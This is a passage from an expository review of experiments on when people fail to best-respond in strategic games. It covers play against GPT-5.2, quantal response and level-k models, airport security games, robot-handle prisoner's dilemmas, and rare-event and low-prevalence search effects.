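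Against an opponent that copies the player's previous move, cooperating throughout earns an average of 150 points a game (30 points a round for an average of five rounds), or £12 at eight pence a point. Defecting throughout earns 105 points, or £8.40, since the first round pays 37 and the expected four after it pay 17 each. People who defected without chat were therefore giving up money, and when cooperation broke down in those games, the human had defected first in 99.6 per cent of cases. However, defecting is the best response if a player expects the machine to defect. Chat did not change the payoffs, but it may have corrected that expectation. Experience seems to have helped too. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three.

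Chat could also have changed people's motives, if they felt bound by what they had told the model. Anwar and Georgalos ran the sessions without chat in Birmingham and the sessions with AI chat in Lancaster. They expect the change of laboratory to make no difference, but the experiment can't rule out an effect.

The human pairs also played in Birmingham. With chat before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with each other, though the gap was no longer statistically detectable in the last three games. This is consistent with what Karpus and colleagues found, even though the results seem opposed, because cooperating loses the second player money in the Trust game but earns a player money in a repeated game with a partner that copies her. People who mainly want money from a machine would exploit it in the Trust game and cooperate with it here.

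Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of people cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15 per cent with a human partner. They warn against reading too much into this as a sign of unusual trust in the machine, because people who would always cooperate and people who would retaliate at once make the same choices as long as nobody defects. Researchers can distinguish the two only in rounds that follow a defection, which were fewer than one in six with AI chat.

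### What an experiment has to measure

An experimenter needs to know what a person expected the machine to do before calling their response non-optimal. Experimenters can ask, and pay for accurate answers, but people's answers don't always match the beliefs they act on. When Barak and Costa-Gomes showed 72 students the numbers that eight computerised opponents had chosen, 59 found a winning reply. Yet in a two-player contest, only 17 made a choice that plausibly fitted their own predictions about other students. Some of the rest may have reasoned badly, and others may have filled in the prediction form without much thought.

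It is safer to design the choice so that beliefs about what the partner will do can't affect it. The second player in the Trust game already knows what her partner did, and the responder in Osaka could not gain from rejecting 40 points whatever the model did next. Where such a design isn't possible, the experimenter can tell people what rule the machine follows, though this may also change how they feel about the machine.

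The experimenter also has to establish who receives the machine's earnings and who the participant thinks receives them. A participant can choose differently depending on whether she thinks the money goes to nobody, a company or the student in the next booth, even if her own payoffs are identical. Varying the recipient while holding the machine's play fixed is the most direct way to find out how much of a refusal comes from concern about other people.

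However, one can invent a motive to justify any choice, just as one can invent a long-run plan. A proposed motive is useful only if it makes a prediction that the person's behavior could contradict. For example, the wish to beat machines predicted more defection in the Stag Hunt, and that prediction failed. A response is non-optimal only if it serves the person's own aims badly given what she believes, and few of these experiments measured enough to show that. In the last hundred rounds of Wang and colleagues' long game, students who knew they were playing a fixed program still withheld cooperation about a quarter of the time. They may not have discovered that cooperating raised their payoff, or they may have known and refused to be extorted by a computer.

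## Can departures from best response be predicted?

A designer who has to plan for people like Wang and colleagues' students could do much of her planning with a forecast of how often they will pass up money and in which situations. She would also like to know why they do it, but an insurer can price car insurance without knowing why each driver crashed.

Most models that predict departures from best response still assume that people try to get the best result. They also assume either that people make errors when choosing or that they are wrong about what the other player will do.

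### Choosing well most of the time

A person who follows quantal response picks better actions more often than worse ones, but doesn't always pick the best. If the available actions have payoffs u₁, u₂ and so on, the usual formula for the probability of choosing action i is

exp(λuᵢ) / (exp(λu₁) + exp(λu₂) + …).

The number λ measures how precisely she chooses. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows her behaviour approaches a best response. With two actions, the formula depends on the difference between their payoffs. If one pays 1 more than the other, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time when λ = 1 and 95 per cent when λ = 3.

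Under this formula, people make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff. This fits the cursor game, where people stopped a little short of the best position when the bar was nearly flat. Some models of AI oversight include the same kind of noise in the overseer's choices. The value of λ depends on the payoff units, though. Counting payoffs in pence instead of pounds multiplies them by 100, so λ must be divided by 100 to give the same predictions.

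When both players make such errors, each has to allow for the other's. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined quantal response equilibrium in 1995 as a pair of choice probabilities in which each player responds noisily to the other's actual, noisy play. Take Shachat and Swarthout's game again, in which Row wins one token for a match on Left and two for a match on Right, at Column's expense. Let r be Row's probability of choosing Left and p Column's. Left then beats Right by 3p − 2 for Row and by 2 − 3r for Column, so in equilibrium

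r = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(3p − 2))) and p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2 − 3r))).

Solving the two equations together gives:

| λ | Row chooses Left | Column chooses Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 64% |
| 3 | 57% | 70% |
| Infinite (Nash equilibrium) | 67% | 67% |

Row's 48 per cent lies outside the range between random play and the Nash equilibrium. At λ = 1, Column chooses Left slightly less often than in the Nash equilibrium, which makes Right the better choice for Row. Quantal response equilibrium therefore involves more than adding random errors to the Nash equilibrium.

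Only λ is left to fit, but the model makes the strong assumption that each player knows how often the other will err. A person facing a machine with fixed and visible behaviour doesn't need that knowledge, so quantal response alone is enough to describe her choices.

### Being wrong about the other player

Level-k models attribute errors to players' beliefs about each other. A level-0 player usually chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the same game, a level-1 Row player expects Column to choose Left half the time, so she chooses Right, which has an expected payoff of 1, over Left, which has an expected payoff of 0.5. A level-1 Column player chooses Left because he loses less on average with it against a random opponent. A level-2 Row player expects Column to choose Left, so she chooses Left too.

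Here the researcher has to estimate what share of people reason at each level and decide how level-0 players behave. The assumption about level 0 can matter a great deal, since every higher level builds on it.

A level-k player chooses the best response to her beliefs about the other players, though those beliefs may be wrong. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs but sometimes fail to choose the best response. Researchers often combine the two errors. However, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) note in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* that level-k reasoning does not apply when a person can see the other side's strategy before choosing, because she doesn't have to guess it.

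### Failing to follow one's own beliefs

An experimenter can tell the two kinds of error apart by asking people what they expect and then checking whether they act on it. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) did this with 100 students in Nottingham. Each student played eight two-player games, with three options per player and payoffs from £0 to £10. Before choosing, the students ranked all possible pairs of payoffs and estimated how many of ten opponents would pick each option. Their rankings and estimates stayed on the screen while they chose.

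The students picked the option with the highest expected payoff, given their own estimates, 54 per cent of the time. Random choice would have done so about a third of the time. Allowing for risk aversion did not change the figure, and using the students' own rankings in place of money raised it only to 57 per cent. Almost all of that increase came from students whose rankings showed a dislike of unequal payoffs, for whom the rate rose from 54 to 61 per cent. Concern for the other player therefore explained only a small part of the failures.

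The preparation doesn't seem to have helped either. Another 94 students played the same games without it, and their choices fitted the Nash, level-1 and level-2 predictions about as often.

Level-1 reasoning described behaviour best, matching half of the choices. In games with only one Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium matched 27 per cent of choices, less than random choice would. The students expected their opponents to choose the level-1 option about half the time. Someone acting on that belief should lean towards the level-2 option, but only 41 per cent of choices matched it. A model that attributes all the error to people's beliefs is therefore incomplete.

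Quantal response accounts for some of the departures from best response. Students rarely chose an option that was much worse than the best one by their own estimates, but often chose one that was slightly worse. When they did not choose the best option, they gave up an average of £2 in expected payoff. However, a random draw picked only one of the eight games and one of the three tasks for payment, so if all were equally likely, a £2 mistake cost about 8 pence on average.

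The students also made an error that simple noise doesn't predict. They were less likely to choose the best option if it carried a risk of the lowest payoff in the game, but a chance of the highest payoff made no clear difference. A wider spread in the options' expected payoffs made good choices more likely, but did little to predict any single choice. A regression on that spread had a pseudo-R² of only 0.009, where zero means the model does no better than a constant guess.

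### Some games are harder than others

Eight games are too few to show how well these models work in general. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 2,416 two-player games with two options per player, counting each side of a game separately. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people online. Each person played twenty different games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end, so the data show how people approach a game they have never played.

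Zhu and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each option. They treated it as a measure of how much of the behaviour is predictable, and scored the other models by how much of its improvement over random guessing they achieved. The Nash equilibrium scored 22 per cent. A model with level-1 reasoning, quantal response and risk aversion scored 82 per cent, using the same few numbers for all the games. (A score of 82 per cent does not mean that the model predicted 82 per cent of choices correctly. It means that the model closed 82 per cent of the gap between guessing and the network.)

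The remaining gap shrank when they let the level of noise in people's choices differ from game to game. A neural network estimated from each game's payoffs how noisy people's own choices would be and how noisy people would expect their opponents' choices to be. A level-2 model with these estimates scored 96 per cent. Variation in people's own noise mattered more than variation in the noise they expected from opponents, which agrees with Alempaki and colleagues' finding that people struggle to act even on their own beliefs.

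Zhu and colleagues then looked for payoff features that go with noisy choices. Games were harder when reaching the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, or when comparing two options meant weighing gains in one case against losses in the other. It also mattered whether the equilibrium gave the players good payoffs. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity. In games that scored high on it, people's choices depended much less on which option paid more.

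The finding means that the same people sometimes best-respond and sometimes don't, even on the same afternoon. Whether they do may also depend on the stakes. Zhu and colleagues paid one cent per point for one of the twenty games, so an option better by twenty points was worth one extra cent on average. People may have sensibly decided that a difficult game wasn't worth the effort.

### When the leader relies on a tie

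A follower's small errors can be expensive for a leader who has planned around a perfect follower. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, use this game, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose the leader commits to playing a with probability p and b otherwise. The follower gets p from c and 2(1 − p) from d, so she prefers d when p is below 2/3. The leader gets 3 + p if she plays d and only 1 + p if she plays c. He therefore wants p to be as high as possible while she still plays d. The calculated optimum is p = 2/3, which would give him 3.67 if she plays d.

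But at that point the follower gets two thirds from either reply, and the promise holds only if she chooses the one he prefers. Game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if she breaks the tie in his favour and a weak one if she breaks it against him. Pita and colleagues note that the strong version is the usual choice. One justification is that the leader can lower p slightly, which makes d strictly better for her and barely reduces his payoff.

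That works with a perfect follower, but a quantal follower splits evenly between equally good replies, however large λ is, so the leader gets 2.67, the average of 3.67 and 1.67. If the two replies gave him +4 and −4, he would average 0 instead of getting 4. Lowering p slightly barely helps, because with p = 0.66 and λ = 3, the follower still chooses d only 51 per cent of the time.

A leader who expects a quantal follower should give up some of the promised payoff so that the reply he wants is clearly better for her. These are his results when λ = 3:

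| How often the leader plays a | Promised by a perfect follower | Average from a quantal follower |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| 36% | 3.36 | 3.24 |
| Never | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The theoretically optimal plan does worst, and even the crude plan of always playing b does better. Errors mattered less in the cursor game, because a participant who stopped slightly off her best position changed the machine's cost only slightly. When a follower has to choose between separate actions, her second-best action may be very bad for the leader.

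### Guards, doors and treasure

Los Angeles International Airport has used a computer program to randomise its security patrols since 2007. The program solves a Stackelberg game based on the assumption that an attacker watches the patrols and then picks the best target. Researchers can't test that assumption on terrorists, so they built games in which volunteers try to rob places guarded according to the program's schedules.

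In Pita and colleagues' version, three pirates guarded eight doors, one for each of the airport's terminals. Each door had its own rewards and penalties for the robber and the guards. Engineering students at the University of Southern California started with $8, and every point was worth 15 cents. Depending on the condition, they saw where the guards had been in zero, five or twenty earlier rounds, or were given the exact probability of finding a guard behind each door. Including follow-up tests, 218 people played 2,960 games.

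In one of the four payoff structures, the guard schedule designed for a perfect robber should have earned the guards an average of 0.39 points a game. When 40 students played against it with the exact probabilities on the screen, it averaged −2.19. Only five students opened the predicted door. The guards would have lost little if the rest had chosen another door that gave them 0.36, but for the average to fall to −2.19, at least twelve students must have opened one of the two doors that lost the guards around five points each.

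A schedule built for imperfect robbers earned −0.33. Pita and colleagues made two changes to the calculation. First, they assumed that a robber might open any door within 2.5 points of her best one, and planned for whichever of those was worst for the guards. Second, they assumed that people see probabilities as more equal than they are:

perceived probability = α × an equal share + (1 − α) × the true probability.

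α should be smaller when a robber has seen more of the schedule. When robbers had no observations, α = 1 worked best in all four payoff structures, as the theory predicts.

The theory did less well when students had full information. A student who can read the true probabilities on the screen should have α = 0, yet the schedule that earned −0.33 used α = 0.37. Pita and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to evaluate a schedule that spreads the guards very evenly, so the adjustment may have worked for a different reason than the one that led them to include it.

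Pita and colleagues also chose three of the payoff structures so that small departures from the prediction would hurt the guards, so the experiment doesn't show how large the loss usually is. In the mildest of the three, the schedule built for a robber who always best-responds did significantly better than its rivals when people knew the exact probabilities. It lost that lead only after they changed α and tested the new schedule on 40 more people.

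Yang and colleagues first published a method in 2011 that replaced the fixed 2.5-point tolerance with quantal response. They tested it in a similar game, with eight gates and three guards, on online workers who were always shown the exact probabilities. Their schedules earned the guards significantly more than those from Pita and colleagues' method.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports that a newer method, MATCH, beat the quantal response schedules across 100 payoff structures without predicting what attackers would do. MATCH limits how much the guards can lose from an attacker's mistake, relative to what the attacker loses by making it. Its better results make the effort of modelling people seem wasted.

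Nguyen and colleagues thought that the weak point was the payoff in the formula rather than the noise. Yang and colleagues had assumed that people calculate a gate's expected value. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave each gate a score,

−9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

with weights estimated from earlier games, and used the score in place of u, with λ set to 1.

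The two versions can make very different predictions. One of Yang and colleagues' gates has a reward of 8, a penalty of −3 and a guard 59 per cent of the time, so it is worth 1.51 points on average. An invented gate with a reward of 3, a penalty of −3 and a guard 25 per cent of the time is worth 1.50. Quantal response to expected value predicts that people will choose each about equally often, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' score predicts that 82 per cent of those who choose one of the two will pick the lightly guarded gate. People seem to give more weight to avoiding being caught than they would if they considered only expected value.

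Nguyen and colleagues tested schedules based on this score on 22 payoff structures, chosen so that the competing methods would produce different schedules. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. Some were experts who served or had served in an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The columns on the right count payoff structures, and a win or loss means a statistically significant difference:

| Attackers | Gates and guards | Competing schedule | Wins | No clear difference | Losses |
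|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 and 3 | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 and 3 | Built for a perfect attacker | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 and 3 | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers | 24 and 9, original weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers | 24 and 9, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Against the experts, the schedule built for imperfect attackers earned more than the one built for a perfect attacker in all 22 payoff structures. This comparison is the most telling because the experts might have been expected to attack optimally, and the weights came from online workers. When Nguyen and colleagues fitted ordinary quantal response to both groups, λ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the online workers. At those values, experts would choose the better of two gates one point apart 71 per cent of the time, and online workers 68 per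 cent.

The case against MATCH is weaker. Most comparisons among experts showed no clear difference. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH their score and used their model to tune it, their schedule beat MATCH only five times and lost to it three times when tested against the online workers. A leader apparently gains a lot by not depending on a perfect follower, and somewhat less by predicting exactly how the follower will err.

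### Could these models fit anything?

A sceptic might say that a model with an adjustable λ can explain any behaviour after the fact, and this is nearly true for a single choice between two actions. If 73 per cent of people choose the action that pays 1 more, λ = 1 fits perfectly, and some other λ would fit any other share from 50 to 100 per cent. Only a majority choosing the worse action would count against the model.

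The model makes a testable prediction when λ is estimated in one game and kept the same in another. If λ = 1, 95 per cent of people should choose an action whose payoff is 3 higher than the alternative's, so the model is wrong if only 80 per cent do. Choosing a new λ to fit the second game removes this test.

Ordinary quantal response mostly failed to predict people's choices in the security games. Nguyen and colleagues applied Yang and colleagues' λ of 0.76 to 100 payoff structures and checked whether the predicted shares for the eight gates were statistically compatible with people's choices. They were compatible in 8 per cent of the structures. The new score, with weights estimated from only 33 people playing ten other games, was compatible in 51 per cent. A version with two more weights, for the guards' own rewards and penalties, was compatible in 44 per cent. If the new score had succeeded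 because it was flexible, the version with more weights should have done at least as well.

A correct model would pass this test about 95 per cent of the time, but the score passed for only 51 per cent of the structures, so it was detectably wrong for nearly half of them. It was still good enough to place guards well, since a schedule only needs to be roughly right about where people will attack.

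Zhu and colleagues' 96 per cent should be treated with more suspicion than their 82 per cent, because a neural network that sets the noise separately for each game can overfit more easily. They guarded against this by scoring all the models on data left out of the fitting. They also preregistered a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. The complexity index, calculated from the payoffs alone, again identified the games in which choices depended less on which option paid more. It also weakly predicted how long people took and how unsure they felt, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.24, which the researchers could not have produced by adjusting the model to the new data.

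All these successes are in predicting the behaviour of groups. A forecast that 70 per cent of people will choose an action may be accurate without predicting what any particular person will do. The successes also come mainly from studies in which people played each game once. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* points out that models fitted to attackers' past choices ignore how attackers will change after those choices succeed or fail. Someone caught at a lightly guarded gate may avoid it next time even though the schedule is the same, and a λ estimated from first attempts cannot predict that change.

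## Does it matter how the cost reaches the person?

Participants in the cursor game, who watched a bar, came much closer to a best response than the volunteers in the security games, who read their chance of meeting a guard as a percentage. Perhaps people respond better to a cost they experience than to one they have to work out from numbers. The two kinds of game differ in too many other ways to establish this, but other researchers have turned familiar games and gambles into physical tasks, which allows a closer comparison.

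### A prisoner's dilemma made of springs

Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma with their arms. Two players sat side by side with a divider between them, each holding the handle of a robot. They had a second and a half to push their handles forward to a target bar 15 centimetres wide, which they could touch at any point. Each robot resisted as if a spring joined the handle to its starting place, and the stiffness of each spring depended on how far left or right both players' hands were. One end of each bar stood for cooperating and the other for defecting, but the players didn't know this. Braun and colleagues asked them only to do the task as easily as possible.

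The stiffnesses came from the prison sentences in a textbook version of the game. Both players get three years if they cooperate and seven if they defect, while a lone defector goes free and her partner gets ten. Let d be how far a player has moved towards defecting, from 0 to 1, and e how far her partner has. Interpolating between the four sentences makes her spring's stiffness proportional to

3 − 3d + 7e.

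A player who moves all the way to the defecting end takes 3 off her own spring and adds 7 to her partner's, whatever the partner does. Ten centimetres from the start, each player pushes against 5.7 newtons if both cooperate and 13.3 newtons if both defect.

Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials, and the ends of the bars that stood for cooperation and defection swapped at random between sets. Players started each set at chance level and defected more as it went on, until mutual defection was the most common outcome and mutual cooperation was rarer than chance. They learned this from a rather noisy signal, because the distance to the bar varied at random between 5 and 20 centimetres, which could change the force fourfold, and the partner's position affected a player's spring more than the player's own position did.

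Eight other people each played both sides, with one handle in each hand, and all of them mostly cooperated. Braun and colleagues had predicted this by treating the two halves of the brain as cooperating players. A simpler explanation is that one person feels both springs, whose combined stiffness, 6 + 4d + 4e, is lowest when both hands cooperate. On this reading, the single players and the pairs were equally good at reducing the effort they felt, but only the single players felt all the effort their movements caused. The pairs satisfied the best-response claim but still pushed against more than twice the resistance they would have faced if both players had cooperated.

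A second game, in which two players pulled one virtual mass towards a target, gave a similar but less clear result. One player was responsible for moving the mass along one axis, and the other along the perpendicular axis. If both pull diagonally, each hand travels about 29 per cent less than if each pulls straight along its own axis. But a player who pulls diagonally can save effort by dropping the part of her pull that only helps her partner. Pairs tended towards straight pulls and single players towards diagonal ones, though individual games varied a great deal.

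In ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperate almost half the time. Players in the spring game responded more as theory predicts, but this may not be because the cost was physical. They could not feel their partner's spring and did not know that they were affecting it, so they could not choose to spare their partner. Braun and colleagues suggest showing each player the partner's force, or running a similar continuous game for money. Either would help to separate the effect of feeling a cost from the effect of not knowing about the other person's.

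### When straying costs less, people stray more

An exact best response and a noisy one predict nearly the same behaviour in that game. To tell them apart, Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, built three versions of it. Mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium in all three, but the extra resistance player 1 met for moving away from it was high, moderate or low, depending on the version. Player 2's forces followed the same rule in every version.

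If people best-respond exactly, their behaviour should not change between the versions. If they follow quantal response, player 1 should defect less often when cooperating costs her less, and player 2 should behave as before. The players behaved as quantal response predicts. The change in player 1's behaviour was highly significant, and player 2's behaviour hardly changed. Lindig-León and colleagues fitted the quantal response model with one level of precision for each role across all three games.

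However, the model did not predict that Player 1 would avoid the very edge of the bar, where the equilibrium was. The fit improved when Lindig-León and colleagues allowed for people's habits, which they estimated from where players moved in the first trial of each set, before the players could have learned anything about the new forces. People seem to start from a habitual movement and adjust it as far as the cost makes worthwhile.

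Players adjusted mostly between movements. In more than three quarters of trials, the hand finished within 1.6 centimetres of its first sideways position, so players had largely chosen where to go before they felt much resistance there. They learned from the push on the hand where to go next time. A force that a person feels only once might not work nearly as well.

Even a cost that people feel directly doesn't influence everything they do. In *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making*, 31 people reported their choices by moving. When the movement took more effort, 13 took about as long to decide, eight took longer and ten took less time. Effort can also lead people to depart from the task they were given. *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions* (Marcos, Cos and colleagues, 2015) reports that the effort of moving to an answer affected what people said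 they had seen. In the terms used earlier, the arm movement was part of the perceived cost but not the prescribed cost.

### An equilibrium that depends on the model

The experimenters knew each player's cost because they chose the springs, but a robot that helps somebody move has to estimate it. Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, proposed treating each partner in a shared movement as minimising a mixture of error and effort, and noted that this model can describe people well even when they act automatically.

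*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* applies that idea to a wrist exoskeleton, which carries a one-kilogram load while its wearer follows a moving target. The robot sets the weight on her effort to 1, then estimates the weights on tracking errors that would best reproduce her recent movements if she and the robot were at a Nash equilibrium. The "apparent Nash equilibrium" mentioned earlier is the point where those weights settle.

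The estimate assumes that the wearer plays a best response, so it can't show that they do. The estimates do capture something about individuals, because about 74 per cent of their variation over repeated trials was between people and 26 per cent within them. But a wearer who pushed steadily out of habit could also get a steady set of weights, which would produce the same pattern.

A more demanding check is to change the robot's behaviour and see whether the person's estimated weights stay the same, as they should if they describe only her cost. Twenty people wore the exoskeleton at four levels of assistance. With more assistance, they sensibly pushed less and followed the target about as accurately. But the estimated weight on accuracy also fell, so they had not simply found a new best response under the same cost. They may have cared less about accuracy when the robot did more of the work,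 or the model may have left out part of their cost. The model's predictions of the wearer's torque were off by about 0.3 newton metres on average, mostly because they were too low.

The study reports "compelling evidence" that people control their movements in a game-theoretic manner. The results seem to me slightly weaker than that, because they show that people adapt their effort to a partner, which many other theories would also predict.

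### The same gamble as a lottery and as a target

In *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009) compared felt and described risks by giving the same people equivalent gambles in both forms. In the lottery form, a person reads that she has, say, an 80 per cent chance of winning $36. In the movement form, she first practises hitting targets so the experimenters can measure her accuracy. They then draw a target she would hit 80 per cent of the time, offer $36 for hitting it, and ask whether she would rather attempt that target or another.

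Wu and colleagues found that people valued money in much the same way with lotteries and movements, but treated the odds differently. With lotteries, they gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, as people usually do. They did the opposite with movements, and also took more risks.

Wu and colleagues described the distortion with the formula

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ),

where p is the true probability and w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision. At γ = 1 the two are equal. Below 1, the formula produces the pattern seen in lotteries, and above 1 it produces the one seen in movements. Two pairs of gambles from their design show what this does to choices. The values of γ here are only for illustration, and the amounts are each prize multiplied by its weight:

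| Choice | True average of each option | Lottery pattern (γ = 0.7) | Movement pattern (γ = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% chance of $30, or 80% chance of $36 | $28.80 | $26.97 against $25.37: takes the safer | $29.53 against $31.23: takes the riskier |
| 24% chance of $30, or 20% chance of $36 | $7.20 | $8.32 against $8.92: takes the riskier | $6.13 against $5.62: takes the safer |

The movement task reversed the bias, and people did not weigh the odds correctly in either version. *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions* reports that Wu and colleagues also found violations of the independence axiom in both tasks. This axiom holds that adding the same possible outcome to two options should not change which one a person prefers.

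The odds in the second experiment ran from 20 to 96 per cent, so these results may not apply to rare accidents. *Context dependency in risky decision making* notes that researchers usually call an event rare only when its chance is below 20 per cent.

### Are people really better at physical decisions?

In *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good*, Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2013) tried to remove the differences between movement tasks and choices between gambles. They concluded that people only seemed to do worse with gambles because the two kinds of decision were judged by different standards. Many researchers had come to believe that people are nearly optimal when they move and much worse when they choose between gambles.

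Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues' later paper, *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?* (2014), shows how people can aim in the wrong place and still be counted as optimal. In its example, a circle worth 100 points partly overlaps another worth minus 100, so a hit in the overlap scores nothing. Someone with an unsteady hand should aim a little away from the penalty, and the best place to aim scores 88 points on average. Aiming too far away scores 85, a loss so small that the usual statistical test would count the person as optimal. Only someone who aimed much further off, and scored 63, would fail the test.

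Studies of lotteries have typically looked for choices that break a rule of rational choice, and breaking one counts as a failure even if the person loses almost nothing by it. Harrison raised the same problem with auctions. In pointing experiments, Jarvstad and colleagues found that people did not make the best use of the available time or their own precision, even where they might have counted as optimal under the standard analysis.

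Another weakness of the comparison between lotteries and targets is that it changes two things at once, as *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* points out. With targets, the uncertainty comes from the person's own hand instead of from chance, and she sees it as the width of a bar instead of reading it as a number. Either change could explain a difference in her choices.

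### Costs that seldom appear

Wu and colleagues' participants practised before choosing between targets, so they knew roughly how often they would hit. A rare cost, however, may not occur at all while a person is learning.

Most people offered a choice between a 10 per cent chance of £10 and a certain £1 take the gamble. But if they learn about the gamble only by watching its results, most prefer the pound, as *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* explains. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev drew attention to this difference in 2004, and psychologists now call it the description–experience gap. People who read the odds tend to act as if rare events were more likely than they are, while people who learn from experience tend to act as if they were less likely. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*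 describes a common version of the experiment, in which a person can press two buttons as often as she likes to see what each pays, and then makes a single choice that counts.

*Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* gives two explanations: people see too few cases, and they give the latest ones too much weight. The first needs no psychology at all. Suppose a machine fails in 1 per cent of cases, each independent of the rest. The chance that someone who has seen 50 cases has seen no failure is

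0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, or about 61 per cent.

Another 31 per cent of people see exactly one failure, which makes the machine seem to fail twice as often as it does, and about 9 per cent see two or more. The failure rate people see is accurate on average, yet most of them see no failures at all. A person would have to watch 299 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Suppose also that a precaution costs £1 and a failure costs £200. The precaution saves £2 a case on average, so it is worth taking. Someone who concludes from 50 good cases that the machine never fails will stop taking it, like the clerk who stopped checking payment forms, but 50 cases are too few to support that conclusion. A machine that failed 5 per cent of the time would still produce 50 good cases in a row about once in thirteen tries, and the precaution is worth taking at any failure rate above half a per cent.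 The small sample explains why she has seen no failures, but not why she feels sure there won't be any.

Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that someone who reads the true odds has more information than someone who has seen a sample, and also receives it in a different form. They found that choices based on samples depend on how confident a person can be, given the sample, that one option is better. This suggests that part of the gap is a reasonable reaction to knowing less. Jarvstad and colleagues, in the 2013 paper, attribute the gap to researchers' assumption that people's own estimates of the odds match the true ones.

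Missing the rare event can't be the whole explanation, though. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports a gap even when two outcomes are equally likely, and almost anyone who watches for long will see both.

### Missing what is there

People can also fail to notice a rare event when it happens in front of them. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of pictures did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies have found this "low-prevalence effect" with mammograms, luggage X-rays and road hazards.

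Some of this could be a best response, although it looks like a failure to respond well. A thousand pictures contain 500 targets at the higher rate and ten at the lower one. Searching carefully enough to cut misses from 30 to 7 per cent would find 115 more targets in the first case and about two more in the second. If care takes the same effort each time and every miss costs the same, the benefit of care is fifty times smaller when targets are rare. A person who wants to save effort should then search less carefully. Whether she should miss 30 per cent of the targets depends on what a miss costs, and in a laboratory it may cost her very little.

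If that were the whole explanation, making rare targets more valuable should reduce misses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* partly supports this. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but when the rarer targets carried the higher rewards, frequency had a stronger effect than reward.

Some misses don't look like decisions. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 people with targets in 10 and 50 per cent of displays. They attribute the missed rare targets mainly to drifting attention, which a payoff calculation can't easily represent. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* points to how strongly an item has to stand out before people react to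 it, rather than to people giving up the search too soon.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only remedy that helped was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports some success, and the study of intrinsic motivation and false feedback found that both reduced the effect.

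### Which conditions have researchers actually varied?

People seem most likely to respond well to a cost that is immediate, frequent, visible and their own. Researchers have varied each of these, but usually something else changed as well:

| Condition | The closest experimental test | What makes it hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Chasnov and colleagues slowed the machine in the cursor game | Only the part of the cost that came through the machine arrived late |
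| Frequent | Wolfe and colleagues made targets rarer | Careful searching also became less worthwhile |
| Visible | Kopsacheilis kept a record of past outcomes on the screen | The record also changed how people looked for information |
| The person's own | Braun and colleagues gave one person both handles | She also controlled both hands |

The evidence that frequency matters is the strongest, because researchers have varied it directly and found the same effect in many kinds of search. The evidence for immediacy is less direct. People were short-sighted when they played against Chasnov and colleagues' slowest machines, which fits the idea that people neglect delayed costs. But a delay of a few seconds in a game is very different from a cost that arrives next year, and the spring experiments did not vary the delay between a movement and its force.

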